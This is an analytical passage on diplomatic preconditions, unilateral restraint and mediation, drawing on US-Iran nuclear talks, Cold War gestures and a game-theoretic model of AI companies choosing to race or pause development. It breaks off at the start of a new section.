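Nicholas Burns believed that Iran took four and a half months to answer because its leaders were divided. National security chief Ali Larijani's faction seemed to be looking for a way to negotiate, while President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's faction was opposed. If Burns was right, Iran didn't match either the sincere party or the stalling party in the example. The demand may have weakened the Iranians who wanted talks by making them argue for a concession first.

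In July 2008 William Burns, the third-ranking official at the State Department, joined the other powers at a meeting with Iran in Geneva that produced nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. official will join nuclear talks with Iran envoy* (2008) called his attendance a break with long-standing policy. But Philip Zelikow, a former adviser to Rice, insisted that substantive negotiations still had to wait until Iran suspended uranium enrichment, according to Mother Jones' *Washington's Iran Pivot* (2008).

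Barack Obama had campaigned on talking to enemies without preconditions. Four days after Obama's inauguration, William Burns (2009), in *A New Strategy Toward Iran*, asked Hillary Clinton, the new secretary of state, to decide whether suspension of uranium enrichment should be a condition for continuing talks or their "ultimate objective". By April the administration had decided that American diplomats would attend all future meetings and that suspension would remain a goal but no longer be a prerequisite, according to Arms Control Today's *World Powers Invite Iran to Nuclear Talks*. By then Iran had hardened its position. The head of its parliament's national security committee said that suspension was not open for discussion because Iran had mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle.

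The two sides took over four more years to reach an interim deal. On 24 November 2013, Iran agreed to limit its programme for six months in exchange for sanctions relief, according to Dawn's *The invisible man*. It stopped enriching uranium above 5% but kept enriching below that level, so it never met the 2006 demand. A fuller agreement followed in 2015 but later broke down, and UN sanctions returned in 2025.

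### How much of the growth the precondition explains

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Iran's declared nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reported that, a week after Rice's offer, Iran had completed one cascade of 164 linked centrifuges and was installing others. Shortly before the interim deal, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) listed 16,428 centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz, 2,710 at Fordow and 328 in the production area of a pilot plant. The table also includes Arms Control Today's figure for February 2009 and a November 2009 figure from Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*. It leaves out a few hundred research machines.

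| Date | Centrifuges installed | The US precondition |
|---|---:|---|
| June 2006 | 164, with more on the way | Just announced |
| February 2009 | About 5,400 | Still in force |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | Dropped in April |
| November 2013 | 19,466 | Dropped |

Many of the machines were idle. About 10,000 were operating in November 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

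Iran added about 5,200 centrifuges between the first two dates and about 14,100 afterwards, so only 27% of the growth clearly took place under the precondition. If Iran's April 2009 claim to have installed about 7,000 centrifuges was true, the share rises to about 35%. The average pace also rose after February 2009, from roughly 160 centrifuges a month to 250.

According to a memo in a collection of emails released by the U.S. Department of State (2015), the precondition led the United States and Iran into "a dead end", in which Iran responded to each round of sanctions by building more centrifuges. The centrifuge counts partly support this, since neither the demand nor the sanctions stopped the building. But most of the growth came after Washington had dropped the precondition, so something else must have driven much of it.

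Technical progress probably accounts for some of the growth in Iran's centrifuge programme. In August 2006 Iran had installed fewer cascades than American and IAEA officials had expected. The Institute for Science and International Security (2006) reported that Iran's engineers were possibly having trouble with the centrifuges, or that Iran was possibly going slowly on purpose while diplomacy continued. If the trouble was technical, the programme would probably have sped up once the engineers solved it, whatever Washington demanded. If the delay was deliberate, earlier talks might have prolonged it. There was a similar lull in 2013, when Iran added only four centrifuges at Natanz between the IAEA's August and November reports, while negotiations were under way.

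The precondition may have done more harm by wasting time. A freeze in mid-2006 would have left Iran with a few hundred centrifuges, whereas it had almost 20,000 in 2013. Nobody knows whether Iran would have agreed to a freeze during talks after refusing it as a condition for holding them. The precondition can therefore account for at most the 5,200 centrifuges added while it was in force, and probably fewer. Its total effect could still be larger if talks in 2006 would have produced a lasting limit.

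### China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024

American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. In January a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk, according to the Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, announced that China would hold off on further talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. He said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Responding to American complaints that China refused to engage, Lin put the whole responsibility on Washington.

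The United States had told Iran exactly what to do, on the subject of the talks themselves, and inspectors already in the country could have checked compliance. China's complaint came from another dispute, and Lin asked only that Washington respect China's interests and create the "necessary conditions" for dialogue, according to TASS's *China suspends arms control talks with US*. He did not make clear whether the United States would have to cancel one sale, pause sales for a year or end them.

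The United States could hardly have met the demand to end arms sales to Taiwan. American law commits the government to making defensive arms available to the island, and no administration was likely to abandon that policy for another round of consultations. The demand was therefore a poor test of American seriousness, since even a government that sincerely wanted talks would probably have refused it.

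China may have had some other purpose in suspending the talks. It might have hoped that the loss of dialogue would discourage the United States from making another arms sale. It may also have had little interest in the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, finds hints of other motives in Lin's full answer and in the disappointing results of earlier meetings between the two countries' experts. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it could well suspect that arms control would make its inferiority permanent. If that was its real objection, a halt to the arms sales would not have brought it back to the talks for long. The terms that China set for AI talks in August 2026 raise the same question about motive.

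### Ways round a precondition

Two parties can each insist that the other concede first. Scotwork, a firm that trains negotiators, describes such a standoff between the United States and Iran in 2026. Iran would not send negotiators to Pakistan until Washington lifted a naval blockade and released a seized cargo ship. Before considering whether to ease the pressure, Washington wanted Iran to open the Strait of Hormuz and halt enrichment.

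Neither side has to go first if both act at once. By the time Obama took office, the six powers had offered Iran such an exchange, called "freeze for freeze". For six weeks they would seek no new measures in the Security Council, and Iran would add no centrifuges. Iran would give up much less than under a suspension, since its existing centrifuges could keep running. Either side could end its freeze if the talks went badly.

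However, parallel steps are a poor test of sincerity. If a party loses 5 by meeting a demand and gains 3 from the other side's matching step, its net loss is only 2, which a stalling party in the earlier example would also accept. A government that offers parallel steps is choosing to start talks before finding out whether its rival is serious.

Ambiguous wording can also help start talks. Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, arranged the Geneva meeting of July 2008 without announcing which other states would attend. According to Common Dreams (2008), he had to be vague because he did not yet know whether President Bush would accept the formula for informal talks that Iran had already agreed to. Bush sent an envoy, but for a single meeting and on terms very different from those Solana had described to Tehran. The vagueness got the two sides to meet, but left them with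 different ideas of what they had agreed to.

A government that wants to drop its own precondition without admitting it can restate the demand as a goal. When a reporter suggested in April 2009 that Washington had abandoned its precondition, Wood (2009), in *Remarks by Acting Spokesperson Robert Wood on Engagement with Iran*, replied that nothing had changed and that "Suspension is still our goal". Suspension was still the goal, which made the claim that nothing had changed sound true as well.

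Parties can also hold talks about the talks, which scholars call prenegotiation. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat quoted by E-International Relations, divides it into defining the problem, developing a commitment to negotiate and arranging the negotiations. A government can attend such meetings without formally dropping its precondition if officials describe them as something less than negotiation, as the Bush administration did in Geneva.

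Secrecy gives governments more room to explore a deal. In 2013 US diplomat William Burns led secret talks with Iranian officials, flying in unmarked government planes and using back entrances, according to an interview that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015) republished. Neither government had to defend the meetings in public while its diplomats found out whether a deal was possible. Their work became the basis for the interim nuclear agreement that November.

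## Unconditional offers and unilateral restraint

A government can make an unconditional offer, which is an offer to talk without demanding anything from the other side first. It can also limit its own conduct, either whatever the rival does or only while the rival does the same. Offering talks and limiting its conduct commit the government to very different things, and a speech from June 2023 contains an example of each.

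In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023), President Joe Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia and China talks on nuclear arms control without preconditions. He recalled that the United States had promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and was encouraging other countries to do likewise. That promise was unilateral restraint because it did not depend on how other countries responded. He also made a conditional pledge that the United States would keep to the central limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, for as long as Russia did.

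Washington lost almost nothing if Russia ignored its offer of talks. But its promise not to destroy satellites in tests would still apply if Russia conducted such a test. The United States could exceed the New START limits if Russia did, but only after noticing that Russia had, so even a conditional pledge carries some risk once it is in force. A pledge that takes effect only after the rival acts avoids that risk, but two governments that both make one can wait for each other forever.

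An offer to talk is weak evidence that a government wants an agreement, because the offer is easy to make and a government that only wants to look reasonable will make one too. The main risk is looking weak, and a government that expects a refusal may accept that risk because the rival will get the blame.

### How sure a party must be before it holds back

Unilateral restraint is riskier. In the assurance game described earlier, a party that holds back gets 4 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A party that races gets 3 or 2. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the two choices are worth:

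- restraint: 4*q*
- racing: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*q* is at least 2 + *q*, which means that *q* must be at least 2/3. A government that would match its rival's restraint should therefore race if it puts the chance that the rival holds back at 60%, since holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, so the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival is restrained. Restraint would be at least as good as racing only if *q* were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

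The two-thirds threshold comes from illustrative payoffs, and a party can lower it by risking less. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the party could quickly reverse course, restraint would make sense once the chance that the rival would also hold back reached 50%.

### What makes a gesture convincing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy, meaning that the rival has the payoffs of the assurance game and will hold back if it expects the government to do the same. An untrustworthy rival has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and will race. At 50% the government should race too.

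The rival now makes a gesture, such as dismantling some of its weapons. Suppose trustworthy rivals make this gesture 80% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%. Imagine 100 possible rivals, 50 of each kind. The gesture would be made by 40 of the trustworthy ones and 15 of the untrustworthy ones. The chance that this rival is trustworthy is therefore 40 in 55, or about 73%, above the two-thirds threshold. If the rival had done nothing, the chance would have fallen to 10 in 45, or 22%.

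The increase comes from the difference between 80% and 30%. An offer to talk, which perhaps 90% of trustworthy rivals and 80% of untrustworthy ones would make, would raise the same 50% estimate to only 53%. A government that started at 30% would reach 53% after the more demanding gesture, and would need a second, equally informative one to reach 75%. The second might be less informative, though, because a rival that bluffed once will probably bluff again.

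Kydd (2000) shows in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other with gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may fail to separate the two kinds of rival, because an untrustworthy state may gain more from being trusted. With the payoffs above, a trustworthy state that wins its rival's trust gets 4 instead of 2, while an untrustworthy one can exploit that trust and get 5.

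The same payoffs can illustrate his condition. Suppose two states face each other twice, with 60% of the stakes in the first round and 40% in the second. Each thinks the other has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Each expects trustworthy states to hold back in the first round and untrustworthy ones to race. Each will trust the other in the second round only if both held back in the first.

A trustworthy state expects 2 from holding back in the first round, the average of 4 and 0, and 2.5 from racing. Holding back therefore loses it 0.5, or 0.3 after scaling by the first round's 60% weight. But it also gives the state a 50% chance of getting 4 instead of 2 in the second round, which is worth 1, or 0.4 after scaling by that round's 40% weight. The gain is larger than the loss, so the state holds back. An untrustworthy state expects 3.5 from racing in the first round. After scaling, it would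 lose 0.9 by imitating a trustworthy state and gain only 0.6 later, so it races and reveals that it is untrustworthy.

This works only if the first round carries between half and two-thirds of the stakes. If it carries less, untrustworthy states will find it worth imitating the trustworthy ones. If it carries more, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) test Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is some evidence that people read costly signals as the theory supposes, but governments, unlike laboratory players, have to guess the payoffs.

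### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a practical version of reassurance, called GRIT (Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction), four decades before Kydd's paper. In a talk to Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, he argued that each hostile move in the Cold War drew a hostile reply, so a peaceful move might draw a peaceful one. He said words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He also suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that the Soviet Union could see that no first strike was coming.

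The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the book on GRIT that Osgood published in 1962. In practice a government would proceed roughly like this:

1. It announces a conciliatory step in advance, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reply in some form.
2. It carries out the step, even if the other side has not yet promised anything.
3. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time, whether or not a reply comes. It varies them between arms, trade, science and culture, so that the rival cannot predict the next one.
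4. When the rival reciprocates, it takes a bigger risk with its next step.

Osgood's last rule is sincerity, because he thought both allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) recommends steps that are small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking them, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

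Satisfying both requirements is hard. Small steps limit what a government can lose, so it needs less confidence before starting. But an untrustworthy rival also risks little by taking small steps, and may return them while it waits for a better opportunity to take advantage. Bidgood, who favours reviving GRIT between the United States and Russia, notes Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a rival who reciprocates on minor matters will do so when the stakes are higher. She also notes that Osgood's 1980 revision of the rules put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

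### Kennedy's testing halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to agree, but a Soviet test would have released him from the commitment. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the halt was no substitute for a binding treaty but that he hoped it would help to achieve one.

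Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to strategic bomber production, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. The Belfer Center also lists matching cuts in defence budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of nuclear weapons material. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

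This looks like a success for GRIT, but there are other possible explanations. In the same speech, Kennedy (1963) announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. The halt may have helped those talks, but it can't have caused them. The Cuban missile crisis the previous October had also frightened both governments and given them a strong reason to cooperate, with or without a gesture. Kennedy's (1963) *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which asked for the senators' consent, described the treaty as the first concrete result of eighteen years of American effort.

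The halt also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and both sides could keep testing underground. A government with no interest in lasting restraint could have made the same announcement, so on Kydd's theory it should have changed few minds. Khrushchev nevertheless praised the speech to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, the day after their teams initialled the treaty. He may have been responding to its conciliatory tone as much as to the halt.

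It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's article describes him as familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, sent by a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan. This shows that it reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

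By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, blamed bitter objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election year. He also pointed to the Soviet Union's own initiatives, which the United States had apparently not foreseen but had to match to avoid spoiling the new mood. A government that starts such an exchange does not control how far it goes. According to the Belfer Center's article, Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson, so the exchange may have slowed without ending.

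### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The next major exchange, a much larger one, began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for its answer.

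The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and submarines. He also took bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert and announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The exchange took eight days, whereas the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, the strategic arms treaty they had signed in July.

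Bidgood counts Bush's initiative as a case of GRIT. Bush announced it publicly, invited a reply and got one, but the initiative was hardly small, and he did not build up to it with less risky steps.

Much of the trust already existed by 1991. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies Kydd's theory to Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for instance, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack would have given up much more by doing this than one that was not, as Kydd's condition requires. Gorbachev's earlier actions may have made Bush feel able to make such a large gesture in 1991.

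Both presidents also had urgent reasons of their own. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon be independent, and neither government wanted to lose track of them. Bush gave up little of military value, since Germany had reunited and the short-range weapons in Europe no longer had sensible targets. If he wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to gather up the Soviet weapons quickly, the plan would have made sense even without much trust.

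The drawback of this speed was that neither side had to let the other verify what it had done. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

### An offer that failed, 2023–2024

Sullivan made his offer in much worse conditions. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its implementation of New START early in 2023. *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the United States responded on 1 June, the day before Sullivan's speech, by withholding the treaty's notifications about the status and location of U.S. weapons. Sullivan told his audience that talks without preconditions did not mean talks "without accountability".

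Russian officials at first gave different answers. The next day the foreign ministry's spokeswoman rejected any attempt to separate arms control from the wider political conflict (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question*, 2023). Two days after that, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Sullivan's remarks "important and positive" and said he expected practical steps to be taken through diplomatic channels. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, promised to consider a formal proposal.

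In September 2023, Washington sent Moscow an unconditional offer of nuclear arms talks. Flatoff and Kimball (2024) report in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* that the Russian foreign ministry called the idea "unacceptable" in a written reply that December. The ministry cited NATO and the conflict in Ukraine, and claimed that the United States ignored Russia's security concerns. In January the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he saw no basis even for discussing strategic stability. An American official complained that Russia had not even made a counterproposal.

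China's embassy in Washington gave Semafor a different reason, saying that the time was not right because China's nuclear forces were far from equal to those of the United States and Russia. China did meet with the United States in November 2023, and Arms Control Today's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* describes the meeting as candid but without a specific result.

The United States proposed to China advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid dangerous incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that it had received no substantive answer by May 2024. China had its own proposal about promising not to use nuclear weapons first. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told the Senate that other parts of the US government would have to consider it. *China Ties Nuclear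 Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the State Department said it remained open to practical risk-reduction measures even after China suspended the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

Russia refused an agenda limited to nuclear weapons, and China met the Americans but would not bargain. Sullivan had waived American preconditions, but the obstacles were Russia's and later China's conditions, which he could not waive. A larger concession might not have helped. Peskov asked for practical steps, much as Osgood would have advised, but Moscow most wanted a change in American policy on Ukraine, which no administration would have made in exchange for a meeting.

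Sullivan's conditional pledge on the New START limits lasted longer than his offer of talks. Ryabkov said in January 2024 that Russia was still keeping to the treaty's numbers, provided that the United States took no further destabilising steps. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2023, although it could not be certain without inspections. The United States had 1,419 deployed warheads. Each government could keep to the limits without meeting the other or settling anything about Ukraine. But perhaps neither wanted many more warheads in those years, in which case both would have kept to the limits without the pledges.

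### When a company gains by pausing alone

In most of these cases, a party held back to influence a rival, but holding back can also protect the party that does it. In their September 2026 working paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two AI companies and ask when profit alone would lead them to adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

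At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk increases as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

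Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so a firm that races instead of keeping pace with the threshold adds 0.5 to its speed. This adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the growth rate of its profit. If its rival also races, that gain shrinks by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

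Racing together therefore gains each firm only 0.5 in growth over pacing together, and both do better by pacing if the risk of disaster, measured as a rate over the same unit of time, is above 0.5. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up the full 1 by slowing down, so it needs a risk above 1. Between these two values the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other:

| Risk of disaster when racing | What the firms can sustain | Does it pay a leader to slow down first? |
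|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Sometimes, if the rival will also slow down once it catches up |
| Above 1 | Pacing, while permanent racing by both breaks down | Yes, at least briefly, even if the rival keeps racing |

The risk rises during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing as attractive as the rising risk does.

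In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader works out how long to race before slowing down, given that its rival is catching up. If the leader is already above the threshold, slowing down means stopping completely until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up, then advance along with it.

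The leading firm can gain by slowing down first because the danger depends only on the most capable system. Its restraint lowers the risk for both firms, while the follower's restraint would not reduce it if the leader kept racing.

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is exactly at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader resumes racing, the leader's total payoff is 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so slowing down was a mistake. But if the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the same formulas give the leader a payoff of 0.370.

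The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will join in. This threshold is far below the two-thirds needed in the assurance game, because the leader loses only a small lead by trying and can go back to racing as soon as it sees that the rival won't stop. With a lead of 0.5, slowing down at once would be worth only 0.337 even if the rival were certain to join. A strong leader was the most willing to pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but here pausing lets the rival catch up.

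This assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it, which lets a firm race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing can last under their formula only if the rival discovers hidden progress within about 0.6 units of time. If the risk is 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09, because the firms have less to fear from a race. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in September 2026 to admit them without waiting for its competitors.

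The result depends mainly on the disaster hurting both firms. Each firm slows down because a disaster would end its own profits, and it expects its rival to slow down for the same reason. If the leader could escape the damage, perhaps because its system mainly harmed people in another country, it would no longer have that reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments care about more than profit.

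The firms also agree on how large the danger is. Suppose instead that the leader puts the risk at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.3. Because its figure is below 0.5, the rival would race even if it were sure the leader would slow down permanently. A leader that knew this would expect 0.340 from slowing down and 0.345 from racing, so it would race too, although it takes the danger seriously.

A leader that put the risk above 1 would still slow down for a while. But once the doubting rival had overtaken it, the danger to both would depend on the rival's system, and the former leader could no longer reduce that danger by holding back. More gestures of goodwill would not help, because the rival already believes that the leader will hold back. The rival would have to change its mind about the danger.

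## Mediation by a third party

A government that dismisses its rival's warnings, or refuses to hear them, may still listen to a mediator. A mediator is a third party that both sides accept, and it helps them towards an agreement but cannot impose one. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards.

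### What a mediator can do

A host provides a place to meet and sends the invitation, so neither rival has to invite the other. Singapore hosted Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in June 2018 but took no part in their negotiations.

Other mediators carry messages between parties that will not meet, or that meet but don't believe each other. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) calls this information mediation. It is the most common kind of mediation, presumably because it requires little power.

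A mediator may also write its own proposals, as the Holy See did for Argentina and Chile. A government can sometimes accept an idea from a mediator that it would have rejected from its rival, or that it could not have suggested itself without looking weak.

The most powerful mediators are guarantors, which change what the parties stand to gain or lose. They reward a settlement, threaten a party that holds out, or promise to act against whichever side breaks the deal. The United States, for example, supported the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel by giving both countries large amounts of aid.

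A party in mediation can turn down every proposal, whereas in arbitration both sides agree in advance to obey the third party's decision. Governments seldom give up the freedom to refuse on matters of security, and no higher authority could make them comply if they did.

Mediation differs from convening, which only brings people together to discuss a subject. A convener becomes a mediator when the parties to a dispute accept its help in settling it.

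### Consent, and Algeria's role in 1980–81

A party that refuses contact with its rival can refuse a mediator too. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, forbade his officials to meet the envoys President Jimmy Carter sent. Kurt Waldheim, the UN secretary-general, flew to Tehran in January, but Khomeini would not see him. A UN commission went home in March without seeing the hostages.

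Iran's position changed in the autumn of 1980. In September an Iranian official with family ties to Khomeini secretly met Warren Christopher, the American deputy secretary of state, in West Germany. In November Iran's parliament set its conditions for releasing the hostages, and its government asked Algeria to mediate. Algeria already represented Iran's interests in Washington, and Iran's leaders respected it for its own revolution against France.

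From then on the American and Iranian negotiators did not meet. Christopher's team explained its position to Algerian diplomats, who flew to Tehran and came back with questions and demands. Iran's leaders could therefore bargain with the United States while telling their public that they were not talking to it. Even the final agreement of 19 January 1981 was a set of declarations by Algeria that each side accepted separately.

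Algeria also acted as a guarantor. Iran did not want to free the hostages before it had its money, and the United States did not want to pay first. Washington therefore moved almost $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The bank released the money once Algeria had certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. To settle the remaining financial claims, the two governments set up an arbitration tribunal in The Hague whose decisions were binding.

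Algeria, which mediated between Iran and the United States during the hostage crisis, probably didn't make Iran want a deal. Iraq had invaded in September 1980, and Iran needed the money that the United States had frozen. Ronald Reagan was also about to replace Carter and might have offered worse terms. UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim had offered similar help a year earlier, when Iran had less reason to settle. Algeria made an agreement possible between governments that would not meet, but only after both wanted one.

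### Why a mediator that only wants peace may not be believed

In April 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight to recover the Falkland Islands. His envoy repeated the warning to General Leopoldo Galtieri, who replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain did fight. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) uses a model of bargaining to explain why such warnings fail.

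In the model, one side, the holder, has more of something than its challenger may be willing to tolerate. With Kydd's illustrative figures, multiplied by 100, the holder has 60 of a stake worth 100. It would have a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do it harm equal to 30. The harm to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only the challenger knows the amount. If that amount is below 20, the challenger is "resolute", meaning it would rather fight than leave things as they are. The holder makes one offer, and the challenger accepts it, rejects it or attacks.

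The mediator has its own evidence about whether the challenger is resolute, and that evidence is right 60% of the time. Without a mediator, the holder's best offer is to keep 45, which carries a 12.5% risk of war. The holder would keep only about 42 if it believed a report from the mediator that the challenger was resolute, and 50 if it believed the opposite report.

Suppose the mediator's evidence suggests that the challenger would not fight. If the mediator reports this honestly, the holder keeps 50, and the mediator estimates a 20% risk of war. If the mediator instead claims that the challenger is resolute, the holder keeps 42 and the estimated risk falls to about 3%. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will therefore always report that the challenger is resolute. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the report and keeps 45 as before.

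A mediator partial to the holder also wants the holder to keep as much as it safely can, so the holder has reason to believe the mediator when it advises restraint. But a mediator that is too partial will encourage the holder to take foolish risks. If war would cost the mediator 30 as well, the mediator has to care about the holder's share between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the holder does.

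Kydd contrasts Haig, who sympathised with Britain, with Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who in June 1999 persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia favoured Serbia, so Milosevic could believe a Russian who warned him that NATO was preparing to invade. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for ten weeks, so Milosevic also had better evidence of NATO's resolve than Argentina had of Britain's.

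Even a mediator that the holder believes does not always reduce the risk of war, because it will sometimes report that the challenger is weak. The effect depends on how worried the holder was to begin with:

| Chance beforehand that the challenger is resolute | Risk of war with no mediator | Risk of war with a believed mediator |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 67% | 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 29% | 29% | 21% |

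At 67%, the holder is worried enough to concede everything needed for peace, so a mediator can only tempt it to ask for more. At 29%, it would concede nothing, so a believable warning from the mediator helps somewhat.

In Kydd's model, a challenger accepts even a mediator that favours the other side if everyone would take a refusal as an attempt to hide weakness. If people took refusal as a sign of strength instead, the challenger would gain by refusing. Powerful states can often refuse mediation without appearing weak. India, for example, has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir.

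Kydd discusses two ways an impartial mediator might still be useful. It might tell the truth to protect its reputation, although if the holder concedes and there is no war, nobody finds out whether the challenger would have fought. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues similarly that democratic governments make more credible mediators because their news media are more likely to expose a lie. An impartial expert can also help when both sides are uncertain about the same facts, such as what an agreement would do. This may matter more for AI than for most disputes, since neither Washington nor Beijing knows how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

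Partiality can make it harder for a mediator to build trust. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers a mediator that vouches for one side's willingness to cooperate. If the parties deal with the mediator only once, they will believe it only if it cares about the issue itself, holds a moderate position on it, and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. They will not believe a mediator that favours one side or cares solely about cooperation. A friend of China could credibly warn Beijing that Washington would not give way, but it would be less use in assuring Washington that Beijing would keep a promise.

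### When carrying messages adds nothing

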